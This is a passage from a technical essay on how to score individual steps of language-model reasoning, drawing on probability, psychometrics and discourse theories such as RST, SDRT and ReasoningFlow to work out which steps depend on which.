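Conditional scores are also limited because it sometimes isn't clear what should follow from a false premise. Suppose the model had written 12 × 8 = 16. S2 would then give 16 − 20 = −4 pens, and S3 would give −8 dollars from selling them. The arithmetic in S2 and S3 is right, but a careful solver would have stopped at the negative number of pens.

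The usual definition of P(A | B) is P(A and B) divided by P(B). A scorer that is certain of its arithmetic gives the false premise 12 × 8 = 86 probability zero, so scoring S2 given that premise means dividing by zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some logicians avoid this by taking conditional probability as the basic notion. That makes a score for S2 possible but doesn't determine what it should be. In practice, a grader has to check the subtraction in S2 instead.

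Long solutions cause a different difficulty. If each of 100 steps has a 0.99 probability of being right when its premises are sound, the probability that all of them are sound is only 0.37. A scorer that passes any step above 0.5 would pass every step, even though the same probabilities imply that the solution probably contains a mistake.

Philosophers know this as the preface paradox. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, describes an author who believes every statement in a new book but also believes that the book contains errors, because people have pointed out errors in the author's earlier books. Each belief is reasonable, yet they can't all be true. Makinson tentatively answers that a set of beliefs can be irrational even when each belief in it is rational. He admits the "perhaps unwelcome" consequence that an author who wants a rational set of beliefs has to change some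 of them.

The probabilities are consistent. The conflict arises only when a scorer uses a threshold to turn them into verdicts, and a stricter threshold for steps can remove it. In *How to Believe Long Conjunctions of Beliefs*, Bonzio, Cevolani and Flaminio (2021) work out how probable each claim must be before it is rational to believe all of them together. By the chain rule, for example, a scorer needs a conditional probability of about 0.999 at each step to be 90 percent sure of a 100-step solution.

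The 0.37 chance of a perfect solution also doesn't show how many of the 100 steps are likely to be sound. That chance is the same whether no step uses another or each rests on the one before, but the expected number of sound steps is 99 in the first case and about 63 in the second.

### Five steps are not five pieces of evidence

Dependence also affects what step scores show about the model. In psychometrics, the study of tests and measurement, the same problem arises when several reading comprehension questions concern one passage, a group called a testlet. Standard statistical models of tests assume that, for a person of given ability, success on one question doesn't affect the chance of success on another. Questions in a testlet often break this assumption. *A Novel and Highly Effective Bayesian Sampling Algorithm*, a paper on models for such tests, explains that ignoring this dependence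 makes a test look more precise and reliable than it is. Even so, according to *Item Selection Methods for Computer Adaptive Testing With Passages*, scorers often treat related questions as independent for simplicity.

*Test Format and Local Dependence of Items Revisited* discusses the case most like a chain of reasoning, in which a right or wrong answer to one question leads to a right or wrong answer to another, and warns that statistics from such a test can mislead. In the pens solution, treating the five truth labels as separate evidence suggests that the model gets 80 percent of its sums wrong, when it made one mistake in five operations.

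The example with probabilities of 0.9 shows the false precision. The expected number of sound steps is 3.93, with a standard deviation (how much the count varies between solutions) of 1.46. Treating the soundness of each of the five steps as independent would give the correct average but a standard deviation of only 0.88.

A common remedy is to merge the dependent questions. *Translation, cultural adaptation and psychometric evaluation*, a study of a Swedish questionnaire on age-friendly cities, found that the answers were too closely related in 22 of 253 pairs of questions. In all but one of these pairs, both questions were on the same topic, so the researchers merged the 23 questions into nine groups, one for each topic. Merging S1, S2, S3 and S5 would stop one slip from counting four times. But if the merged item could only be right or wrong, one slip would get the same score as four separate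 slips.

### Six requirements for giving credit

These arguments suggest six requirements for a scheme that assigns credit to steps:

- Charge a mistake once. S2, S3 and S5 should not lose credit for the slip in S1.
- Leave independent steps alone. The credit for S4 should not depend on S1, or on which of them the model writes first.
- Never reward an added mistake. After the slip in S1, writing 86 − 20 = 76 should not raise the total.
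- Restore credit after a repair. If the model writes "12 × 8 is 96, not 86", steps that use the 96 should earn full credit, and the total should be higher than without the repair.
- Ignore splitting and padding. Writing S5 as two lines, or adding an obvious remark, should change nothing.
- Weigh a mistake by what rests on it. A slip in S1 should cost more than a slip in a remark that no other step uses.

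The requirement to leave independent steps alone is the hardest to argue against. Outcome rewards violate it, but only because a single score for the final answer doesn't show where the solution went wrong. The other five requirements depend more on the purpose of the scoring. Penalizing a mistake only once suits a teacher or a developer looking for the cause of a failure, while a judge of competition proofs may not care how many steps a mistake spoiled. Refusing to reward added mistakes makes sense for grading an argument, but someone who only wants the answer has no reason to reject a solution in which two mistakes cancel out.

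Even if credit is restored after a correction, the original mistake must still be scored. *OPV* (2025) instructs its verifier to accept a mistaken step if later steps correct it accurately, and to accept a whole solution if its conclusion is right and at least one of its approaches is sound. *Beyond the First Error* restores credit only to the correction and what follows from it. Accepting the mistaken step suits a judgment of the finished argument, but in training it would leave the model's mistake out of the feedback.

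Splitting solutions into steps causes trouble because there is no agreed size for a step. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) divides solutions at blank lines. This gave about 16 steps per solution for one mathematics model, but as many as 447 for models that reason at length. The researchers therefore merged short neighbouring steps until no solution had more than 50. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues had a language model redivide every solution, and they discarded any whose final answer changed.

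Padding is more contestable because it wastes the reader's time, and a developer may want to discourage it. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) aims to shorten solutions. It gives a step positive credit only if the step raises the model's confidence in the right answer above its previous highest level, so a step that repeats known results gets no positive credit.

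The requirement to weigh mistakes is the most open to dispute, because it needs a measure of how much depends on a step. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026), on reasoning about medical images, gives exponentially larger penalties to earlier invalid steps. But a step's position is a poor measure of how much depends on it. If the model worked out the delivery cost first and got it wrong, that mistake would receive the heaviest penalty, even though only the final subtraction uses the result.

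A more exact measure comes from logic, where the philosopher Ernest Adams refined the theorem on uncertainty by giving each premise a weight. A premise has weight 1 if the conclusion doesn't follow without it and weight 0 if it plays no part. If either of two premises would be enough, each has weight one half. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* gives an example with four premises, with uncertainties of 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11. The weights lower the limit on the conclusion's uncertainty from 9/11 to 3/11, because either of the two middle premises would be enough and the last is irrelevant. On the same principle, a slip should lower the score less if the model also reached the result by a separate route.

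### How the common rules do

The next table shows the results of four rules for combining step scores when the scores measure validity, with 0.9 for every valid step and 0.1 for every invalid one.

| Requirement | Average | Minimum | Product | Stop at the first mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge a mistake once | Yes | Only the worst one | Yes | Only the first one |
| Leave independent steps alone | Yes | No | Yes | No |
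| Never reward an added mistake | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restore credit after a repair | No | No | No | No |
| Ignore splitting and padding | No | Mostly | No | No |
| Weigh a mistake by what rests on it | No | No | No | No |

Under the minimum, independent steps still affect one another, because once S1 has the lowest score, the score for S4 makes no difference. Using the minimum in training also makes the order of the steps matter. *Stop Summation* gives the worst step's score to that step and every step before it, and gives zero to every step after it. Its reason is that the earlier steps led the model to the bad one. But if the model had written S4 first, S4 would be penalized for a multiplication unrelated to it.

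Order matters even more for the streak score, a rule that *Grounding the Score* tested. Each correct step adds the length of the current run of correct steps, and each incorrect step subtracts 1. Before rescaling, the pens solution gets −1 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 points on validity. If the model writes S4 first, the same reasoning gets 1 − 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 6.

Padding the pens solution with one correct but useless remark raises the average of its scores from 0.74 to 0.77 and lowers their product from 0.066 to 0.059. *SeekJudge* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, averages its step scores to remove the direct reward for longer runs, but easy steps can still dilute the effect of a bad one. Adding the remark to the pens solution leaves the minimum unchanged as long as the remark scores above 0.1. With real scorers, though, a longer solution has more chances of receiving a low score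 by accident.

Zheng tested the opposite of padding by deleting a step from one solution in each set of 32, rescoring the shortened copy and putting it in place of another candidate. Deleting a step removes a factor below 1 from the product, so the shortened copy can score higher unless the scorer penalizes the gap. In all 14 combinations of seven scorers and two problem sets, the deletion changed the winning solution more often under the product than under the geometric mean, by 9.6 percentage points on average. The difference was small for the Qwen scorer, with 12 changes under the product and 7 under the geometric mean on 397 grade-school problems.

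Such differences often can't be seen in accuracy figures. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* compared the product of the step scores with the last step's score as ways to choose among eight solutions, and the two methods' average accuracies differed by at most one point for four Qwen and Llama models.

Replacing validity scores with soundness scores fixes one problem but creates others. With soundness scores, the average for the pens solution is 0.26, and it rises to 0.74 if the model repairs S1 in its second step. A slip in S4 alone gives 0.58, so the average also reflects which sentences depend on a mistake. But it no longer counts each mistake once, since the solutions with one slip and four slips both get 0.26. Truth scores are worse, because wrongly writing 86 − 20 = 76 after the slip in S1 raises the average from 0.26 to 0.74.

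A better formula can't fix this. A rule that uses only validity scores can't reward the repair, because the repaired solution, like the original, has one invalid step followed by four valid ones. Soundness scores alone can't distinguish one slip from four. Doing both requires validity scores together with the dependency graph, which means giving up composition as well as locality.

Even with the graph, the requirements can conflict. If a scheme weighs a mistake by counting the steps that rest on it, splitting S3 into two lines makes the mistake in S1 count as more serious. Penalizing only the mistakes that the final answer rests on avoids this, but a model could then follow the four mistakes with an unsupported sentence, "In fact, the shop has 140 dollars left", and give that as its answer. The answer would no longer rest on any of the four, so the scheme would penalize one mistake instead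 of four. To prevent this, the scheme has to cancel the penalty for an earlier mistake only when the step that replaces it is sound.

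## What theories of discourse say about dependence between sentences

The graph for the pens is easy to draw because each equation repeats the numbers it uses. In ordinary prose, a sentence can depend on an earlier one without repeating anything from it, so the reader has to infer the connection. Linguists studied such connections long before language models wrote chains of reasoning. They designed two theories, Rhetorical Structure Theory and Segmented Discourse Representation Theory, for purposes other than scoring, though both look as if they could supply the dependency graph that scoring needs.

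### Nucleus and satellite

Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST) grew out of an attempt to program computers to write. According to the RST site's *Introduction to RST*, Bill Mann, Sandy Thompson and Christian Matthiessen found in about 1983 that no theory of text structure was detailed enough to guide such a program. They developed RST by studying carefully edited texts, and Mann and Thompson (1988) set out its standard form in *Rhetorical Structure Theory*.

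An analyst first divides a text into units, usually clauses. The analyst then joins neighbouring units with named relations such as Evidence, Elaboration or Condition, and joins the resulting spans in the same way until one tree covers the whole text. In most relations, one part, the nucleus, matters more to the writer's purpose, and the other, the satellite, supports the nucleus. In *RST Revisited*, Stede counts 21 such relations among the 24 in the 1988 paper. The other three, Sequence, Contrast and Joint, link parts of equal rank.

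The definitions describe effects on a reader. For example, Evidence applies when the reader might not believe the nucleus as strongly as the writer wants, will believe the satellite, and will believe the nucleus more after understanding the satellite. An analyst who labels two clauses "Evidence" therefore makes a claim about what the writer intended.

Mann and Thompson's deletion test helps to tell a nucleus from its satellite. Stede gives the example of a writer who announces "Tomorrow the weather will be nice", adds "I listened to the latest forecast on the radio", and concludes that a picnic is possible. The text still makes its point if an editor deletes the remark about the radio, but that remark has no obvious place in the text if the editor deletes the claim about the weather instead. The claim about the weather is therefore the nucleus, and the remark about the radio is the satellite.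 The writer could also replace the radio with a newspaper without changing the purpose of the text.

### Importance to the writer is not dependence

The forecast is also the writer's reason for expecting nice weather. If the writer misheard it, the claim about the weather and the plan for a picnic both lose their support. The deletion test therefore marks the forecast sentence as expendable even though the other two depend on it.

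The same thing happens if the model states its conclusion about the pens first and then explains it. Suppose a scorer gives full weight to the main nucleus and halves a sentence's weight for each satellite that contains it.

| Sentence | Satellites it sits inside | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|
| The shop has 117 dollars left. (S5) | 0 | 8/19 |
| It paid 15 dollars for three deliveries. (S4) | 1 | 4/19 |
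| It earned 132 dollars by selling 66 pens at 2 dollars each. (S3) | 1 | 4/19 |
| It had 66 pens to sell because 20 of its 86 had broken. (S2) | 2 | 2/19 |
| The 86 pens came in 12 boxes of 8. (S1) | 3 | 1/19 |

If S1 has a validity score of 0.1 and the other four sentences each score 0.9, the plain average is 0.74 and the weighted average is 0.86. S1 contains the solution's only error but has the smallest weight, even though three of the other four sentences depend on it.

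Reversing the weights wouldn't solve the problem, because a premise can also be the nucleus. RST's Cause and Result relations differ only in whether the cause or the effect is the nucleus. In a report about damaged stock, the nucleus of "twenty pens broke, which left 66 to sell" is the breakage, which is also a premise for the 66. Moser and Moore, in *Toward a Synthesis of Two Accounts of Discourse Structure*, match the nucleus and satellite to a ranking of the speaker's intentions. That ranking describes a sentence's purpose and doesn't show which premises it depends on.

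Stede doubts that even importance is a single property. He and his colleagues asked students analysing German newspaper commentaries why they had chosen one span over another as the nucleus. Their reasons included the text's overall purpose, one span being a main clause and the other a subordinate one, and the next sentence returning to the same person. If that last reason is accepted, a later sentence in a model's reasoning can change the importance of an earlier step without using it.

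The tree structure also limits which dependencies RST can represent. RST relations join only neighbouring spans, and each span has one parent. If the model wrote the delivery cost between S1 and S2, the tree couldn't join S1 directly to S2. If a later sentence used the 86 again, S1 would need two parents. Reed and Daskalopulu, in *Modelling Contractual Arguments*, found similar limits with legal contracts, where clauses refer to one another across the document and one clause can have several functions.

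Their other objections concern arguments in general. RST has no single relation for "this supports that". Evidence, Justify, Motivation and several others can all express support, but they also occur in text that isn't arguing for anything. RST also allows a text to have more than one correct analysis, whereas argument theorists assume that each argument has one structure, even if they disagree about what it is. Reed and Daskalopulu warn that if an argument had several correct structures, it could turn out both good and bad. The RST site allows multiple analyses when a text is ambiguous or when a combination best captures the writer's intent. That is reasonable for describing prose, but whether S2 uses the 86 from S1 shouldn't depend on what the analyst thinks the writer was trying to emphasise.

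### What a writer commits to

The philosopher Nicholas Asher and the linguist Alex Lascarides developed Segmented Discourse Representation Theory (SDRT), which gives relations between sentences their own truth conditions. In *Segmented Discourse Representation Theory*, Lascarides and Asher use the example "Max fell. John pushed him." Readers understand that the push caused the fall, although neither sentence states it. SDRT represents this link as a relation called Explanation, which is true only if Max fell, John pushed him, and the push caused the fall.

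Relations that require both parts to be true are called veridical. They include Explanation, Elaboration, Narration, Background, Contrast and Parallel. Alternation, which corresponds to "or", is not veridical because it leaves both parts unasserted. The same is true of Consequence, which is signaled by "if", so a writer can use it without believing either part. Correction is not veridical because it requires its first part to be false.

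| Relation | Example | The writer commits to | Does a mistake in one part make the other unsound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Only 66 pens were left to sell. Twenty had broken. | Both parts | If the explanation is also the reason given for the claim |
| Elaboration | The shop had costs. It paid for three deliveries. | Both parts | If the general claim rests on the detail |
| Narration | The shop received 86 pens. Then 20 broke. | Both parts | No |
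| Contrast | The shop earned 132 dollars, but deliveries cost 15. | Both parts | No |
| Alternation | The shop received 86 pens or 96. | At least one part | No |
| Consequence | If the shop received 86 pens, it has 66 left. | The link only | No |
| Correction | The shop received 86 pens. No, it received 96. | The second part only | No |

The last two columns differ because commitment and dependence are different. In the Contrast example, the writer is committed to both amounts, and the delivery cost is right even though the 132 dollars is wrong. SDRT is therefore more useful for deciding which sentences to score as claims than for deciding which sentences depend on which. As with the proof by contradiction, a scorer shouldn't mark "the shop received 86 pens" false inside a conditional, because the writer isn't committed to it.

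SDRT also allows one sentence to have several links. In a dialogue from Lascarides and Asher, speaker A says that Max owns several classic cars, B denies it, and A replies that Max owns two 1967 Alfa spiders. The reply both corrects B and elaborates A's first claim. A repair in a chain of reasoning can also have two roles. For example, "12 × 8 is 96, not 86" contradicts S1 and supplies the number for the next calculation.

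Another part of the theory, the right-frontier constraint, limits which earlier sentences a word such as "this" can refer to. In an example from Lascarides and Asher, three plaintiffs each make a complaint, and the next sentence is "But the jury didn't believe this." Here "this" can refer to the third complaint or to all three, but not to the second alone. The constraint could help a grader find the premise that a phrase such as "this total" refers to. It is less useful when a step names its premise, since S5 can use the 132 from S3 by repeating the number, however many unrelated sentences come between them.

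Lascarides and Asher also separate working out the structure of a text from judging whether it is true. In their example, a writer states that number theory contains unsolvable problems, then gives a famous conjecture about even numbers as an instance. Readers can see that the second sentence elaborates the first without knowing whether anyone can settle the conjecture. A grader can therefore draw the dependency graph before deciding which steps are right.

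### Premises that work together or alone

Even a correct graph with an arrow from every premise doesn't fully determine which conclusions a mistake undermines. Argument theorists distinguish linked premises, which support a conclusion only together, from convergent premises, each of which supports it separately. The final subtraction in the pens solution has linked premises, because it needs both the 132 dollars and the 15. Suppose instead that a solver concludes that 76 pens are left because 96 − 20 = 76 and someone counted 76 on the shelf. These premises are convergent, so the count would still support the conclusion if the subtraction were wrong.

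The definition of soundness used so far fits only linked premises, because it requires every premise to be sound. When premises are convergent and each is sufficient, a valid step is sound as long as at least one of them is. If two premises each independently have a 0.9 chance of being sound, the conclusion has a 0.81 chance of sound support if it needs both premises and a 0.99 chance if it needs only one.

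In everyday arguments, convergent premises often give partial support. A shopkeeper may decide to order more pens because the last ones sold quickly and because a school has asked for some. If the school cancels, the decision has less support but still has some. A scorer can record this loss with a probability but not with a label of sound or unsound.

Two lines of reasoning may also look convergent when both depend on the same earlier sentence. After S3, the model might check the income by calculating 86 × 2 = 172, then subtracting 20 × 2 = 40 to get 132 again. Both calculations use the 86 from S1, so their agreement is no evidence that the 86 is right.

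Reed and Daskalopulu object that RST can't represent standard patterns of inference. One such pattern is modus ponens, in which "if P, then Q" and "P" together give Q. The two premises are linked, meaning that neither gives Q without the other. An RST tree can attach both premises to the conclusion as support, but it can't show that the conclusion needs both.

### A scheme for long chains of reasoning

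In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) designed a scheme for the long working that reasoning models write out, which contains plans, doubts, checks and abandoned attempts. They found that existing theories of discourse fit it poorly for two reasons. Well-edited prose seldom shows its author checking the work, and it often refers forward to something the reader hasn't reached. A language model writes from left to right, so each step can use only what comes before it.

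The basic unit is a sentence, but annotators split a sentence if its clauses have different roles. In "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check", the first half is a calculation and the second half is a plan. The scheme has eight types of unit. The three main types are reasoning, planning and reflection. The other five (fact, restatement, assumption, example and conclusion) are special cases of reasoning. Text from the user, such as the question, gets a separate label.

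Lee and colleagues connect the units in a graph instead of a tree, with every arrow running from an earlier unit to a later one. Arrows may cross, and several later units can use the same earlier one. The next table lists the 14 arrow labels. Its last column is an inference from the label definitions and not part of the scheme. "Yes" in that column means that a mistake in the earlier unit makes the later one unsound.

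| Relation | Earlier unit → later unit | Does a mistake pass along it? |
|---|---|---|
| Infer | Premise → result | Yes, unless another premise is enough |
| Restate | Claim → its repetition | Yes |
| Elaborate-fact | General fact → more specific fact | Only if the specific fact rests on the general one |
| Exemplify | Concept → instance of it | Usually not, since the instance can be right on its own |
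| Execute | Plan → step that carries it out | No, though the step may be useless |
| Proceed | Content → plan it motivates | No, though the plan may be a bad one |
| Decompose | Broad plan → more detailed plan | No, for the same reason |
| Verify | Claim → plan to check it | No |
| Backtrack | Plan → alternative plan | No |
| Positive | Claim → approval of it | No; approving a wrong claim is a new mistake |
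| Negative | Claim → rejection or doubt | No |
| Uncertain | Claim → confusion or uncertainty | No |
| Support | Claim → same claim, derived independently | No, unless the two derivations share a premise |
| Attack | Claim → contradiction or correction | No |

Most of the 14 relations don't pass mistakes from one sentence to another, so a grader who treats every connection as a premise will blame too many steps on an early mistake. In the pens solution, S1 → S2 is an infer relation. If the model then writes "Let me check the boxes" and "12 × 8 is 96, not 86", S1 has a verify arrow to the first sentence and an attack arrow to the second, and neither relation passes on S1's mistake.

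An infer arrow can also start from an assumption, as in the proof by contradiction. *ReasoningFlow* treats each assumption as the start of a scope, meaning the steps that hold only if the assumption does. Lee and colleagues searched the graphs for typical patterns and found 161 proofs by contradiction and 2,514 cases in which the model tried one possibility after another. These patterns covered 41.9 percent of all assumptions. The scheme doesn't mark whether the infer arrows leading to a step are linked or convergent, so a grader would have to add that.

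Reflections help indicate whether a step is correct, even though no later calculation needs them. In mathematics and science problems, 78.1 percent of the steps that reasoning models commented on favourably were correct, compared with 66.2 percent of those they were uncertain about and 45.6 percent of those they rejected or doubted. A model judge decided which steps were correct, so the exact figures are less certain than their order. A negative comment is therefore a reason to recheck a step, although almost half of such steps were correct.

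### How reliably people and models apply it

Four of the researchers tested the scheme by annotating 31 solutions to problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with two people working separately on each. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.885 for the types of unit and 0.919 for the arrows, counting both whether two units were connected and how the connection was labelled. Agreement was high, but the annotators had helped to design the scheme, all worked from the same division into units, and read solutions from only one model. People who know the scheme only from its instructions may agree less.

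The annotators disagreed most often about whether a unit was reasoning or something else. For example, one labeled a sentence about using the midpoint formula to find a point's coordinates as reasoning, and another labeled it as planning. Such a disagreement also changes the arrow leaving the unit from infer to execute, which affects whether a mistake can pass along it.

Language models then annotated 1,260 solutions from five models, about 248,000 steps in total. The best model for labelling arrows, Gemini 3 Pro, reached an F1 score of 0.646 against the human annotations. F1 combines the share of predicted arrows that are right with the share of true arrows found, and 1 is perfect. When the researchers corrected 30 of the automatic annotations by hand, the originals scored 0.869 against the corrected versions. That score is probably too high, because people who edit a draft tend to leave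 doubtful decisions in place.

The lower score would be a serious limitation for grading. If a model finds each true arrow with a probability of 0.65, and its misses are independent, it finds all four arrows in the pens graph only 18 percent of the time. The real figure could be higher, because arrows between premises and results may be easier to find than the average arrow. Lee and colleagues still use the automatic graphs to study large patterns. For example, they find that most mistaken steps never feed into the final answer, though missing arrows could make the share of such steps look larger than it is.

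### Dependence in the text and inside the model

Another way to look for dependence is to intervene in the model. The researchers tested a method called Thought Anchors, which works on one pair of steps at a time. It records the probability that the model assigns to each word or part of a word in the later step. It then blocks the model's attention (the mechanism that draws on earlier text) to the earlier step and calculates the probabilities again. The more the probabilities change, the more the later step depends on the earlier one.

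Lee and colleagues tested whether these scores could predict the arrows in *ReasoningFlow*. On competition problems solved by the model QwQ-32B, the scores did better than chance but not significantly better than linking each step to the ones just before it. In the pens solution, that method would wrongly link S3 to S4.

The result doesn't prove that the written structure misrepresents the model's computation. Earlier studies that Lee and colleagues cite found that distance between steps alone adds noise to such measurements. The two methods also measure different things. If someone hides S1, the model may recompute 12 × 8 from the question and still predict a similar next step. Masking would then show little dependence, even though S2 as written still takes its 86 from S1. A scorer needs the connections in the text to grade the written argument. Masking is better suited to testing whether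 an earlier sentence influenced what the model wrote next.

### Adjusting sentence scores with a discourse tree

Researchers have used RST to adjust sentence scores in a related task, checking whether a summary is faithful to a long document. Standard methods score each summary sentence between 0 and 1 for agreement with the document, then take the average or the minimum. Zhong and Litman (2025), in *Discourse-Driven Evaluation*, first examined 3,138 summary sentences that people had checked for errors, and found that sentences with errors tended to be less central in the RST tree and to have a more complicated internal structure.

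They turned both findings into a correction. If s is a sentence's original score, x its centrality in the tree and m the average centrality in the summary, the first adjusted score is:

s^(1 + m − x)

Suppose s is 0.8 and m is 0.5. A peripheral sentence with x = 0.2 gets a score of 0.8^1.3, or about 0.75, while a central one with x = 0.8 gets 0.8^0.7, or about 0.86. A second exponent, 1 plus the height of the sentence's own part of the tree, lowers the scores of complicated sentences. If the peripheral sentence has a height of 1, this exponent is 2, and its score falls from 0.75 to about 0.56.

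This method lowers the scores of peripheral sentences because errors are more common there. It doesn't make those errors count for less, even though peripheral sentences are less important in RST. In the prose version of the pens example, it would lower S1's score further rather than give S1 less weight.

The results were mixed. Zhong and Litman measured how often a scorer ranks a faithful summary above an unfaithful one, where guessing gives 50 percent. For the scorer AlignScore, the correction raised this figure from 77.5 to 81.2 percent on summaries of scientific papers and from 73.5 to 76.6 percent on legal summaries. AlignScore's average on a benchmark of five kinds of documents fell slightly, from 65.8 to 65.7. The averages of two other scorers on the same benchmark rose from 68.0 to 68.3 and from 60.8 to 62.6.

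Most of the gain seems to come from the sentence's complexity, not its centrality. When the two were tested separately on four sets of long documents, complexity helped more every time. On government reports, for instance, complexity raised the figure from 83.2 to 84.6 percent, while centrality raised it to 83.7. Neither part uses the names of the relations. The results give some support to using structure as a clue to where errors are, but the method doesn't test whether tracing a mistake from sentence to sentence improves a score.

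### How well models find discourse structure in 2026

A scorer that relies on discourse structure also needs a program that can find it. *Worth Their Weights?* (Gessler and Zeldes, 2026) compares several kinds of RST parser, which divide a text into units and build the tree. The best system, a fine-tuned 31-billion-parameter model, set a new record on a standard set of newspaper articles. It scored 98.2 out of 100 for finding the units, but only 55.1 for complete parts of the tree, where the span, nucleus and relation must all be right.

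Parsers identify small parts of the tree much more accurately than large ones. When Gessler and Zeldes supplied the correct units, each parser identified 91 to 94 percent of two-unit spans, but the best result they report for spans of 9 to 16 units was 58.7 percent. Long chains of reasoning depend heavily on connections across such large spans.

Prompting a general model without training it for the task worked much worse. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 28.2 for complete parts of the tree, partly because it produced an unusable tree for 9 of the 38 articles. Gessler and Zeldes chose this model because others could reproduce the test with it, so the strongest commercial models may do better. People also find the task difficult. *Examining the rhetorical capacities of neural language models* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2020) cites a human accuracy of only 65.8 percent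 on naming the relations, but that figure uses an older scoring method and can't be compared directly.

SDRT parsers score higher on some dialogues. In *Japanese Discourse Structure Analysis Based on Segmented Discourse Representation Theory Using LLMs*, Tomisaki, Mikami and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 8 billion parameters on English conversations and their Japanese translations. In both languages, the models reached an average F1 of about 0.79 on conversations between players building structures in Minecraft. On chats from a trading game, the average was about 0.60. GPT-5.5, which newer OpenAI models have since overtaken, scored 0.72 on the Japanese Minecraft conversations with four annotated examples and 0.41 with none.

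These averages hide failures on relations that matter for scoring. On the Minecraft conversations, the fine-tuned models scored 0.72 to 0.75 for corrections but 0.00 for both explanations and conditionals. The test set contained only 16 explanations and 13 conditionals, and the training data had few of either, so more examples might help. Tomisaki and colleagues also found that the models relied mainly on the pattern of earlier relations and much less on the content of the earlier sentences. This strategy is workable in Minecraft because players building a structure tend to repeat the same pattern of instruction and action. It would be a poor way to find the premises of a calculation, where the connection often depends on a single number.

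## Finding which sentences depend on which

A scorer doesn't need a full discourse tree. It needs the links from each premise to the steps that use it, and it can ask a language model for those directly. But a claim such as "S2 depends on S1" can mean three different things:

- Need: S2 follows only with the help of S1.
- Presentation: the text offers S1 as the ground for S2.
- Cause: the model wrote S2 because it had written S1.

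In the pens solution, S2 probably depends on S1 in all three ways, because S1 is the only source of the 86. If the model instead multiplies correctly, writing 12 × 8 = 96 and then 96 − 20 = 76, the text still presents the product as the basis for the subtraction. But a reader can work out 76 from the question alone, so the subtraction no longer needs the earlier sentence. The model may not have used that sentence either, if it had worked out 76 before writing anything.

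A step can also depend on a premise that the text doesn't refer to. For example, "That leaves 117 dollars" comes right after the delivery cost, but it also depends on the 132 dollars from S3.

One sentence can also cause another without supporting it. If someone deletes S2 and has the model rewrite S4, the model may fill the gap with "86 − 20 = 66" instead of moving on to the deliveries. S2 would then be a cause of S4, although the delivery cost is calculated without it.

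### How closely causes follow the text

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) describes a deletion test for whether one sentence depends on another. The researchers remove an earlier sentence, have the model rewrite a later one with random sampling turned off, and rate how similar the new version is to the old. A low rating counts as a causal link between the two sentences.

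Testing for dependence by deleting one sentence can miss a real link when the same information appears elsewhere in the text. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), interventions on a single step rarely affected whether the model could reach the right answer, which the researchers attribute to redundancy in the reasoning. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) instead replaces a step's content inside the model. In the small model Qwen3-4B, this changed the final answer to the one the researchers had predicted in 78.3 percent of 851 trials, compared with 8.9 to 12.5 percent when they altered random positions. The test problems chained together only a few facts, so there was less redundancy to hide the effect.

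Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measured how much a step's causes differ from its premises. For each step, they calculated how much the earlier text changes the model's predictions, and how much of that change remains when the model is given only the question and the step's premises. For a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, the premises left 18 to 26 percent of the dependence unexplained on three benchmarks, compared with 3 to 5 percent for the final answer alone.

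Most of what influenced the model was in the premises. Some of the unexplained part may be harmless, such as copying notation from an earlier line. Some may also come from mistakes in the graphs, which a language model drew, because a premise missing from a graph looks like hidden dependence.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, draw the causal graph directly. They divide the influence on each new piece of text among everything before it, so that the shares add up to 1, and multiply the shares along each path. If S2 takes 80 percent of its influence from S1, S3 takes 70 percent from S2, and S5 takes 60 percent from S3, then the path from S1 through S2 and S3 carries 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 34 percent, of the influence on S5. The method sets negative influences to zero, so it can't show that one sentence made another less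 likely.

A grader has to judge the reasoning the model offers, so the most important dependencies are the ones presented in the written argument. *Dependency Graphs of Mathematical Arguments* (Park, 2026) defines links this way for mathematical papers. A link from A to B means that the author used A to justify B, even if B can be proved without A.

### Enough to check a step, and nothing more

Mukherjee and colleagues define the premises of a step by two conditions. The premises must be enough to verify the step, and removing any one of them must make the step impossible to verify. For S3 (66 × 2 = 132), S2 alone meets both conditions. S1 and S2 together fail the second because S3 can still be verified without S1.

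The definition doesn't always give a single answer. A checker could verify S3 from S1 and the question by doing the subtraction, so the set containing only S1 also qualifies. The checker could even verify S5 without S4 by working out the delivery cost again. To get one answer, a grader has to limit how much work the checker may do in a single step. Mukherjee and colleagues leave this limit to the language model, which they ask to name the earlier steps that the next one "directly relies on". That wording is closer to how the solution presents its reasoning than to what a checker needs, which is what their definition covers.

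Because premises are defined as what a checker needs to verify a step, a wrong step can still have them. For example, 86 − 20 = 56 doesn't follow from any premises, but a checker still needs S1 to know that the model was subtracting from 86. Liu and colleagues require premises to be enough to derive the step, so under their definition this step would have none.

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) reports that links between wrong claims are useful in practice. Its method removes doubtful claims from a model's answer, along with the claims that depend on them, until what remains is correct at a chosen rate. In the paper's ideal graph, only claims that follow from established facts need links. In half of the graphs that contained wrong claims, GPT-4o also linked those claims to one another. On ten competition problems, GPT-4o's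 graphs worked better than ideal graphs drawn by hand, because the extra links made the method less likely to keep a claim after removing the mistake it came from.

### Asking a model for the premises

Mukherjee and colleagues compared two ways of extracting the links. In the first, the model is given the question, the solution so far and the next step, and lists all of that step's premises at once. In the second, it checks separately whether each earlier step is a premise. This pairwise method takes ten queries for the five sentences in the pens example and 4,950 for a solution of 100 steps.

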